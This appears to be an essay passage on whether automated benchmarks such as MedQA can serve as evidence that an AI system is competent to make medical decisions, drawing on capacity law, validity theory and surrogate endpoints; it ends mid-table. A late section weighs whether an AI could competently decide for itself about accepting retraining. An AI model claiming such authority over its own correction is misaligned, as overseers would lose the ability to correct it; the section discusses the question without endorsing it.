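# Short capability tests as a proxy for an AI system's competence to decide

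## What short tests measure and what competence to decide requires

A short capability test is an automatically scored set of questions or tasks used to estimate what an AI system can do. A well-known medical example is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), last updated that April, ranks OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52% of its answers correct, and the next two models are within 0.2 percentage points of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the ceiling to distinguish one good model from another.

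*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Her surgeons recommend amputation below the knee, but she refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and would rather die whole. A system with o1's score very probably knows the treatments for gangrene and the risks of each. Whether it should decide if her leg is amputated is a separate question. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of language models on the Spanish residency examination, goes as far as to claim that a health system can't use a headline accuracy figure to answer any of the questions it would have to ask before deployment.

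The woman has grown more confused over the past year and now seems depressed, so her own doctor faces a similar question about whether her refusal is competent. For people, medicine and law answer this with a functional standard, which states what whoever is deciding must be able to do in a particular decision, rather than requiring a certain diagnosis, rank or general score. Writers call this ability "capacity" or "competence", and many, including Appelbaum, use the two words interchangeably.

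### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso gave an early statement of the four-part standard in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988).

Understanding means grasping what the doctor has disclosed about the condition, the proposed treatment, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives, including no treatment. The examiner asks the patient to explain all this in their own words. The woman with the ulcer would have to explain that the surgeons want to remove part of her leg and that she will probably die if they do not.

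Appreciation means recognizing that the information applies to the actual situation, not just being able to repeat it. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* quotes a passage in which Grisso and Appelbaum say that people lack appreciation when they do not accept the relevance of a disorder, or of the consequences of treatment, to their own circumstances. A patient might correctly say that untreated gangrene kills and still believe that her own foot will heal.

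Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and use that comparison to reach a choice. If the woman says she values a short time with both legs more than a longer life with one leg, she has reasoned from consequences to a decision, even if her surgeon disagrees.

Expressing a choice is usually trivial. A patient fails at it when she cannot indicate a preference at all, or when a psychiatric or neurological condition makes her accept an operation, refuse it and accept it again within a day.

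Appelbaum concludes that the woman is competent if she can do all four things, and that neither depression nor mild cognitive impairment rules that out. But he thinks she should have to do them rather well because her life is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* notes that some theorists add a fifth requirement, a reasonably stable set of values, since nobody can weigh risks against benefits without one.

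Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision by any means. Retaining the information for a short period can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe section 3 as a "functional" test that looks at the decision-making process itself. They interpret the communication requirement broadly, so a patient with locked-in syndrome who can blink for yes and no meets it.

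The drafters of the Act deliberately left out appreciation, the ability to apply information to oneself, but it still appears in court judgments. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, a content analysis of judgments, sorted the reasons that judges and expert witnesses gave for their findings and found that appreciation was the largest category. A companion article, *Broad concepts and messy realities*, reports that the material consisted of 1,416 passages from 131 judgments between 2008 and 2018. The researchers defined appreciation broadly, which must have helped make it the largest category. Still, courts seem to find it hard to explain a finding about capacity without considering appreciation.

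### One decision at one time

Capacity in this sense is specific to a particular decision and time. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) gives the example of a patient who can consent to a new medication but not to high-risk abdominal surgery. Fever or sedation can take capacity away for a day, so Appelbaum advises doctors to examine a patient on at least two occasions before finding incapacity. The final judgment is yes or no, even though the abilities it depends on come in degrees.

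A diagnosis cannot replace this inquiry. Section 2 of the Act, reproduced in vLex's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, forbids a finding of incapacity based merely on age, appearance or a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. Appelbaum estimates that roughly half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia are impaired in at least one of the abilities, so a doctor who inferred incapacity from the diagnosis alone would be wrong very often.

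On the usual view, the outcome of a decision also can't show whether the person was competent to make it. Barstow and colleagues say that doctors should honour a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion if the patient shows the four abilities, however bad the choice looks medically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that a decision can be irrational enough in itself to show incapacity. They imagine a depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive treatment out of an irrational fear, after consenting to it and benefiting from it before.

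### An intelligent man whose capacity was in dispute

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003) concerned a man whose intelligence nobody doubted. Scott Starson had no formal training in physics but had published in the field, once with a Stanford professor. He had also been in and out of mental hospitals since 1985, mostly with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and was detained after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. He refused the medication his psychiatrists proposed, which included antipsychotics and mood stabilisers, and they found him incapable of making that decision. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board agreed with them, but two Ontario courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court ruled for Starson, six to three.

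Ontario's statute requires a person to be able both to understand the relevant information and to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. Justice Major, for the majority, had no doubt about Starson's understanding. He held that appreciation means being able to apply the information to one's own circumstances and weigh it. A patient need not call his condition an illness, but he must be able to recognise that it may affect him. Starson had told the Board that he had shown the symptoms behind the doctors' labels, and he wanted to stay in hospital for therapy. He knew that the drugs would slow his thinking, and he objected to them for that reason, because earlier drugs had left him unable to do physics. The Board found that he did not appreciate that he might get worse without treatment, but nobody at the hearing had asked him about it. Major added that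 failing to appreciate something does not prove an inability to appreciate it, since the doctors may not have explained it, and that the Board had let its view of Starson's best interests influence its finding about his capacity.

Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted much of this law, including that capacity takes more than intellectual ability and that disagreeing with one's doctors does not prove incapacity. She asked whether the Board could reasonably have found Starson incapable, and she thought the evidence was ample. One psychiatrist had testified that Starson, who had a good memory, might well repeat the drugs' side effects but had no appreciation of what they could mean for him. Starson maintained that medication had no benefits at all, and he expected to return without treatment to a life "even better than it was before". McLachlin concluded that his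 delusions kept him from relating the information to his own case. She also doubted that he understood the information, but she based her opinion mainly on his lack of appreciation.

The two sides disagreed about whether Starson could apply what he knew to his own situation, and the evidence was what he said when people asked him about it. An intelligence test or a written exam on the pharmacology of antipsychotics would have given both sides the same score without resolving their disagreement.

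### What a short test of an AI system records

Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* is built in the usual way, with 1,000 fixed multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. A program gives each answer a 1 if it exactly matches the key and a 0 otherwise, and the system's score is the average.

Short capability tests are attractive because they are inexpensive and fast, and their results are easy to compare. No clinician has to read the answers, and a developer can repeat the test on every new model. All systems face the same questions, so Vals AI can list accuracy, price and response time in one table. Assessing a patient's competence takes longer. The most widely used structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, takes an experienced interviewer about 20 minutes, and Appelbaum says the evaluator must then combine the results with other information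 before reaching a judgement. The interview is also poorly suited to ranking people because its content is drawn from each patient's own decision.

Scores on short tests are useful for comparing models, for example when a hospital is choosing between two. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four medical test sets. The strongest exceeded the human-expert baseline on two of the sets, while the smaller models trailed their larger counterparts by 8.7 percentage points. But the paper also says it is unclear whether such scores reflect clinical competence.

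Multiple-choice questions test the four abilities unevenly. They test understanding, at least of general medical facts, but reduce expressing a choice to picking a letter. They score reasoning only by its result, so a right answer reached for a bad reason earns full marks. Many exam questions also describe a patient and ask for general knowledge to be applied to that patient, which is part of what appreciation involves. But the examiner has already selected the relevant facts, so the system never has to notice that something is missing or that the patient differs from the written description. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists what practice requires beyond a written exam: taking a history, examining the patient, considering contraindications, communicating uncertainty and deciding on incomplete information.

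An average score also doesn't show where the errors are. A score of 96.5% on a thousand questions means thirty-five wrong answers, whether they concern rare syndromes or everyday drug doses. This would matter less if the system could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, extra medical training reduced a model's overconfidence but also lowered its accuracy, and did not improve its ability to separate correct answers from errors. The four models in that study were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

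*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) goes further, arguing that a licensing score "points the wrong way" as evidence of fitness to triage patients without a clinician. It grants that the best models now rival or exceed physicians on demanding diagnostic tasks, but cites a trial in which people with AI help fared no better than people without it. The paper overstates its case, because a high score isn't evidence against fitness to triage. The score is evidence about something else, and the danger is in treating it as evidence of fitness.

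### Deciding for others and deciding for oneself

"Fit to decide" can mean fit to decide for other people, as when a system sorts emergency patients or selects their treatment. Nearly all the evidence about AI systems concerns this meaning. The phrase can also mean fit to decide for oneself, as a patient does in giving consent, and the legal standard developed around that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines decisional capacity as people's ability to make their own health care decisions, and explains appreciation partly as recognising that one's own life, values and future are at stake. Whether an AI system could consent to something therefore depends first on whether it has anything at stake, which a medical examination does not test. For a system that decides about someone else, appreciation must have the narrower meaning of recognising that the information applies to this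 patient in these circumstances.

Some of the law's protections for patients do not apply to AI systems. The majority in *Starson* quoted an earlier judge on "the right knowingly to be foolish", and Canadian law, like English law, presumes that an adult is capable until someone proves otherwise. Both rules protect a person's authority over their own body. A system that decides for a patient has no such authority, so its results matter as well as its reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to presume it fit to decide.

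### Two kinds of error

Researchers check a short test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available judgement of whether a decision-maker meets the functional standard. A false pass occurs when a decision-maker passes the test without meeting the functional standard, and a false fail occurs when one fails despite meeting it. With patients, a false pass may let someone refuse a life-saving operation without understanding what the refusal means, and a false fail takes the decision away from someone entitled to make it. With an AI system that decides for others, a false pass exposes patients to an unfit decision-maker, and a false fail deprives them of a useful one.

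Diagnostic studies usually treat incapacity as the condition to detect. Sensitivity is then the share of people without capacity whom the test flags, so low sensitivity means many false passes. Specificity is the share of people with capacity whom the test clears, so low specificity means many false fails. A stricter pass mark generally reduces false passes but increases false fails.

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the number by which the result multiplies the odds of incapacity, which are the chance that someone lacks capacity divided by the chance that they have it. The ratio is high when the result is much more common among people without capacity than among people with it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by six, not the probability, and the resulting odds depend on how common incapacity is in the group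 being tested.

All these measures depend on the reference standard being correct, but for capacity that standard is unreliable. Appelbaum reports a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and rated the patients' competence. Their agreement was 0.14 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers gave physicians specific legal criteria, similar to the four abilities, agreement rose to 0.46. Even with these criteria, some of the gap between a short test and expert judgement will come from disagreement among the experts.

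## When a test can stand in for a standard

A short test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adopts the view from educational measurement that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not of the test itself. A high MedQA score may show that a system would pass next year's licensing exam but still be poor evidence that it should decide whether to amputate the leg of a woman with a gangrenous foot.

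### Kinds of validity

Suppose a developer claims that a system for advising on amputations "understands the risks and alternatives" and offers a test score as proof. Psychologists have several names for what the score would need in order to support that claim.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test covers only part of the ability, as it would here if every question were about the operation's death rate. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than that ability affects the score, such as a grader's preference for long, fluent answers.

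Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions cover every important part of the ability. For the amputation claim, they would have to cover the risks of the operation, of a smaller operation and of no treatment. Having many questions doesn't guarantee this. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that matched 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule, to the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and no questions covered evading human oversight.

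Criterion validity is agreement between test scores and an independent outcome that matters. It is concurrent if the outcome comes from about the same time, for example when a panel of surgeons questions the system at length about the same patients. It is predictive if the outcome comes later, for example when reviewers count how often the system's advice overlooked a serious risk in the following year. A hospital would most like to know the predictive validity, but somebody has to run the system for a year to measure it.

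Scores should also agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these two the core of construct validity as psychologists first formulated it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropping eight whose scores were saturated or too sensitive to formatting. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks on how the models ranked about as well as benchmarks of either kind agreed among themselves. When they predicted the agreement between two benchmarks from what the two shared, a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138).

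Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks under rather coarse labels and did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on every test, so they have not proved that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in these models. Still, the title of a test is weak evidence of what it measures, and a test called "understanding of risk" might mostly measure general ability and skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

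Some theorists add consequential validity, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains as considering the real-world impact of interpreting and using a test. If a hospital stops having a surgeon check the system's advice because of a high score, the evaluation of the test should include any resulting harm.

Adding more questions of the same kind does not always help. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that one set of observations can fit two hypotheses that disagree about every future case. A run of correct answers is equally consistent with a system that understands the risks and alternatives and with one that recognizes patterns in questions from familiar sources. The two would behave differently only outside the test, for example with a patient whose notes leave out her heart disease.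 Sound studies can also fail to build on each other. One may show that a base model answers exam questions well, and another that doctors catch most errors in a finished product on their own wards, but the second does not rely on anything the first showed. Reynolds's real example is from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because of their design, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

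### The review of 445 benchmarks

Only about half of published language-model benchmarks come with any evidence of construct validity, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. A second reader repeated the work on 46 articles, and the two readers agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

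Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against an answer key contributed to the score in 81.3%, and only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. In 31.2%, the benchmark was compared with a more realistic setting, which is the closest of these measures to a check of criterion validity.

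How the items were chosen also matters. Human exams and other existing sources supplied at least some of the items in 38.2% of the benchmarks, and exam writers choose items for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Medical exam writers make similar choices when they simplify a case to fit one paragraph.

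The review makes eight recommendations to anyone building a benchmark:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test items turn up in a model's training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim to construct validity.

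Under the first heading, the reviewers also ask for any sub-components to be measured separately. A test of fitness to decide would then report understanding, appreciation and reasoning separately, because a single average could hide a complete failure in one of them.

The review covers only conference papers, so it misses tests that AI companies release themselves and tests in medical journals. It also assesses whether benchmarks follow good practice, rather than whether they are valid. A benchmark could follow all eight recommendations without predicting anything about a system's performance on a hospital ward, and careless documentation wouldn't necessarily prevent a benchmark from predicting it well.

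### Performance and competence

A student who cheats on an exam can do well without being competent, and a competent student who panics can do badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses these examples to separate performance, which is how closely behaviour matches the standard for a task, from competence, which is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to suspect that a language model has performed well without being competent, but hardly ever suspect that a competent model has performed badly.

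The suspicion of cheating is often justified. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified malignant skin cancers from photographs partly by checking for a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system was tested on whether one sentence follows from another, and it did well because certain keywords happened to accompany the right answers. Shortcuts like these produce false passes, which can't be detected from the score alone.

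A model can also fail a test for an irrelevant reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar. They showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. The second method often gave better results, so some models that failed the explicit question were still tracking the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can follow another person's mistaken belief. In these tests, a model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability. Too little computation can also cause failure. A model that fails a problem when it must answer at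 once may solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. A memorized response can also interfere with a general method the model has learned.

Comparing machines with people is unfair when an obstacle unrelated to competence affects only one side. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes its remedy from studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping probably reflects poor motor control. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he still didn't learn its grammar, which confirmed the difference from people. To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone proposes giving the machine human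 limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

Preparing people and models differently for a test can reverse its finding. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen later put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

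Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine isn't really competent if it reaches the right answers by a method humans don't use. A model with a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. Memorizing a huge table of sums would not be enough, because the model would fail on sums outside the table.

The opposite worry is that people credit machines with too much. Millière and Rathkopf themselves call this perhaps the more irresponsible bias, and fluent text encourages it. Critics can also overcorrect, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, a system that misses a drug interaction may be no worse than the doctor it would replace.

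Competence that a system has but fails to show matters less to someone deciding whether to trust it than to a cognitive scientist. A hospital needs to know what the system will do with the hospital's own records. If the system fails a test because it misreads the layout of the laboratory results, and the wards use that layout, the failure counts even if the system could do better with cleaner input. It is reasonable to object that a test is unfair when the obstacle exists only in the test.

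### Why a test made for people may not carry over

A licensing exam for doctors leaves out many skills but still gives examiners evidence of them, because in people the tested and untested skills tend to occur together. Someone who can work through a written case has usually also spent years around patients, and will usually notice when a patient's story makes no sense.

We cannot assume that a machine that passes a test has the other abilities we would expect of a person who passed it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that we see a person do something and quickly judge what else they can do, but that this generalization does not apply to AI systems. Among older machines, Firestone mentions one that defeated champion quiz players but put Toronto in America, and others that solved college mathematics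 problems but could not add up a row of ones. Current systems don't make those particular mistakes, but that doesn't mean their abilities go together the way a person's do.

If 90 of every 100 human candidates who pass an exam can also take an adequate patient history, but only 40 of every 100 AI systems that pass can do so, then a pass is weaker evidence of that skill in an AI system than in a person, even though the questions and pass mark are the same. Psychologists call the relations between an ability, other abilities and observable results a nomological network. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that capability tests need one, and concedes that borrowing the networks of human psychology may be a problem. The same relations might hold for machines, but someone has to show that they do, and probably has to show it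 again when developers change how they train the systems.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial of a cholesterol drug would have to run for years to count heart attacks, so researchers may measure artery wall thickness instead. This is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that replaces a slow outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when such a replacement is legitimate, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out as four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a test score.

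| Prentice's condition | For a drug | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention affects the true outcome | The drug changes the rate of heart attacks | New training changes how well the system decides |
| The intervention affects the surrogate | The drug changes artery thickness | New training changes the test score |
| The true outcome depends on the surrogate | People with thicker walls have more heart attacks | Systems with higher scores decide better |
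| Given the surrogate, the intervention makes no further difference to the outcome | People with equal thickness have equal risk, with or without the drug | Systems with equal scores decide equally well, however they were trained |

A correlation between scores and good decisions satisfies only the third condition. Suppose systems that score 70% handle 60 of every 100 real cases well, and systems that score 90% handle 80. A developer then drills one of the weaker systems on old exam papers until it too scores 90%. If the drilling taught it nothing else, it still handles 60 cases well, but anyone relying on the correlation would expect 80. The fourth condition fails because two systems with the same score now differ in how many cases they handle well, depending on how they got that score.

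This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that when many developers try to improve on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive are those that suit the benchmark. The field's methods gradually become fitted to the test, even if no model ever sees the questions. A test may therefore start as a good proxy and become a bad one after people have spent years trying to beat it.

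*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that meeting even the full set of conditions doesn't establish a causal link, because some third factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. It also mentions the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. Similarly, training that rewards an AI system for quickly choosing one of five lettered answers might raise its exam scores but make it less inclined to ask for a missing blood test.

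*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criteria's main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that a short test of an AI system meet them perfectly. It matters more that a marker can satisfy the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another, so evidence that a score tracked good decisions under last year's training methods may not apply to this year's.

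### How certain a user has to be

No proxy is perfect, so anyone relying on one needs to know how much error to tolerate. Call the cost of trusting an unfit system c1 and the cost of refusing a fit one c2, and let p be the probability that the system is fit, given that it passed the test. Trusting the system has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, because it does harm only if the system is unfit. Refusing it has an expected cost of p × c2. Trust is the cheaper choice when

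(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2,

which rearranges to

p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

If trusting an unfit system is as bad as refusing a fit one, the system only has to be more likely fit than not. If trusting an unfit system is 20 times as bad, p, the probability that the system is fit, must exceed 20/21, or about 95%. If it is 50 times as bad, p must exceed 50/51, or about 98%.

This p is the chance that a system that passes the test is fit to decide, so a score of 96% on the exam does not mean a 96% chance of being fit. As with medical tests, the chance also depends on how common fitness is in the group tested. Suppose half of the candidate systems are fit and 95% of the fit ones pass. For a passing system to have 20 to 1 odds of being fit, fit systems must pass 20 times as often as unfit ones, so no more than 4.75% of the unfit ones may pass. For 50 to 1 odds, the limit is 1.9%. If only one candidate in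 five is fit, the limit for 20 to 1 odds drops to about 1.2%. These limits are very hard to meet with a test that nearly all good models pass.

The rule assumes that right decisions have no downsides and that the only choices are to trust or to refuse, though a hospital could also use the system under supervision. Using a system in a thousand hospitals does not by itself change the threshold, because it multiplies the harm of a false pass and the lost benefit of a false fail equally. The threshold does change if a thousand identical mistakes do more than a thousand times the harm of one, for instance by overwhelming the people who would have corrected them.

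### Whether the threshold should rise with risk

Under this rule, when the stakes are higher, a user must be more certain that a system is fit, but what counts as fit stays the same. Writers on patients' capacity disagree about whether that is enough. In the 1992 English case *Re T*, the court held that "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviews 41 publications on the question. Twenty-two support a substantive version of risk sensitivity, in which a patient needs greater abilities when more is at stake. Twelve support only an epistemic version, in which the abilities required stay the same but the doctor needs stronger evidence of them, and seven support neither.

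Defenders of the substantive view say that it fits what doctors and courts already do, and that it balances the two errors, since wrongly honouring an incompetent refusal does more harm as the danger grows. Berens and Kim say that few defenders explain this balancing in detail. It is in effect the argument about c1 and c2. Taken strictly, that argument supports only the epistemic view, because it shows that the doctor should be surer of the patient's competence but not that the patient needs greater ability.

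Eleven of the publications object that, under the substantive view, the same patient could be competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse it, which seems incoherent. Eleven, not all the same ones, warn of paternalism, because a doctor who dislikes a refusal can raise the standard until the patient fails to meet it. Five suggest that risky decisions call for greater ability only because they tend to be more complicated.

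Paternalism is little concern when an AI system decides for others, because refusing to trust it takes away nobody's authority over their own body. The asymmetry also looks less odd, since a hospital could sensibly let a system approve a routine antibiotic but not withhold one. The choice between the two views still affects practice. On the epistemic view, a hospital would gather more evidence on whether the system meets the same standard, while on the substantive view it would set harder tasks. More answers to the same questions would satisfy neither view if the exam covers only part of what the decision involves.

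### Appreciation in an AI system

Appreciation is the hardest of the four abilities to apply to a machine, because it is usually defined in terms of the patient's own situation. For a system that decides about someone else, there is a good argument for defining it more narrowly, as recognizing that the information applies to this patient. A surgeon who decides for an unconscious patient isn't at risk herself, and nobody concludes that she can't appreciate the danger. An examiner can look for this ability in the system's behaviour. If the notes are changed to show that the woman is unlikely to survive a general anaesthetic, the recommendation should take that into account. If the notes omit something essential, the system should ask about it.

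Arguably, the system should also have to recognize when a case is beyond it, since its own limits are part of the patient's situation. Israelsen and colleagues say that autonomous systems generally lack this awareness, which people expect of one another. They propose that a machine compute five indicators of its own competence, including how good the likely outcomes are, how good its problem-solving method is and how well its model fits the world. They worked out two of these in detail and tried them on a simulated delivery robot. The method is for systems that plan with an explicit model of possible actions and results, so it would not transfer directly to a chatbot. But it shows that a designer can build and test one part of appreciation without settling what the machine experiences.

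A critic may reply that such a system only imitates appreciation, because nothing matters to it. Millière and Rathkopf answer a related objection by saying that if an ability's definition includes its human implementation, machines lack the ability by definition and there is nothing to investigate. This answers a critic who insists on a human brain, but it is a weaker reply to one who says that good doctors check the chart again because they care about patients. Checking again is behaviour, though, so an examiner can test whether the system does it.

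The dispute is harder to settle when a system decides for itself, for example about whether to accept retraining. On one view, a system can appreciate the effects of retraining only if its future can go well or badly for it. A system with no interests could describe those effects perfectly without appreciating them. On the rival view, appreciation means applying the information to oneself and weighing it, which is close to what Justice Major required of Starson. A system would then qualify if it correctly expected retraining to change its later answers and took this into account when choosing.

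The rival position has the advantage that researchers could test it by comparing a system's predictions about itself with its later behavior. They could rely much less on what it says. The judges in *Starson* used a man's statements about his life as evidence of how he saw it, whereas a language model learns to produce such statements from text in which other people describe their own lives. Even a system that predicted itself without error might have no interests, in which case a right to decide for itself would protect nobody.

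## Cognitive screening compared with expert judgements of patients' capacity

Hospital doctors use the Mini-Mental State Examination, which takes a few minutes and has a maximum score of 30. A patient gives the date and the place, remembers three words, counts backwards by sevens, follows simple instructions and copies a drawing. None of the questions concerns the treatment on offer, so a good score is at most indirect evidence that the patient can consent to it. Researchers have compared scores with experts' judgements of capacity, which makes the test the closest human precedent for using an exam score to judge whether an AI system is fit to decide.

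### A study of 100 inpatients

In 1999, researchers in Ontario published a study of 100 consecutive patients on medical wards who each faced a decision about a major treatment or an invasive procedure. Each patient was either refusing treatment or accepting it without seeming clearly capable to the treating clinician. The study therefore left out patients who accepted treatment and seemed clearly capable, since they would not need a test.

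A research nurse gave each patient a standardized version of the Mini-Mental. The treating clinician, a resident or a medical student, then interviewed the patient using the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a guide to questioning someone about one particular decision. It covers whether the patient can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences, the same two requirements the judges applied to Scott Starson. The clinician gave one of four ratings, from "definitely incapable" to "definitely capable". For the reference standard, two experts independently assessed the patient, and if they disagreed, a panel watched videotapes of both assessments and decided.

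The researchers summarized accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient without capacity has a worse result than a randomly chosen patient with capacity, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The Mini-Mental scored 0.93 and the interview 0.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Surprisingly, the Mini-Mental, a test of memory and orientation, did as well as a conversation about the actual decision. This is probably because people on medical wards mostly lose capacity through confusion or dementia, which also greatly lower scores on the test. However, the two methods have different likelihood ratios, even though the areas under their ROC curves are similar.

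| Result | Likelihood ratio for incapacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental, 0 to 16 | 15 | 5.3 to 44 |
| Mini-Mental, 17 to 23 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 1.2 |
| Mini-Mental, 24 to 30 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Interview, definitely incapable | 20 | 3.6 to 120 |
| Interview, probably incapable | 6.1 | 2.6 to 15 |
| Interview, probably capable | 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Interview, definitely capable | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

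At the extremes, the two methods are about equally informative. But a Mini-Mental score from 17 to 23 barely changes the odds, and its interval includes 1, so it may not change them at all. Every interview rating, even a hesitant one, changes the odds. The intervals are wide because the study had only 100 patients and divided them into bands.

### The middle of the scale

In *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, Sessums and Zembrzuska (2011) reviewed 43 prospective studies of patients without severe mental illness. Mini-Mental scores below 20 had a likelihood ratio of 6.3 for incapacity, compared with 0.87 for scores from 20 to 24 and 0.14 for scores above 24. They concluded that the test is useful only at extreme scores.

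The chance that a patient lacks capacity depends on these ratios and on how common incapacity is. In the review, 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, so the odds before any test are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. A score below 20 multiplies those odds by 6.3, which gives 2.21. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the chance of incapacity is 2.21/3.21, or about 69%. A score from 20 to 24 gives odds of 0.31 and a chance of about 23%, close to the 26% before the test. A score above 24 gives odds of 0.05 and a chance of about 5%.

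If doctors judged incapacity by a low score alone, nearly a third of the patients who scored below 20 would wrongly lose the right to decide. The chance that a patient with a given score lacks capacity also depends on how common incapacity is in the patient's group. The review found incapacity in only 2.8% of healthy older people, and Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, quote its figure of 44% for nursing-home residents. The table gives the chance of incapacity after the test, assuming the same likelihood ratios in all three groups.

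| Mini-Mental score | Healthy older people | Medical inpatients | Nursing-home residents |
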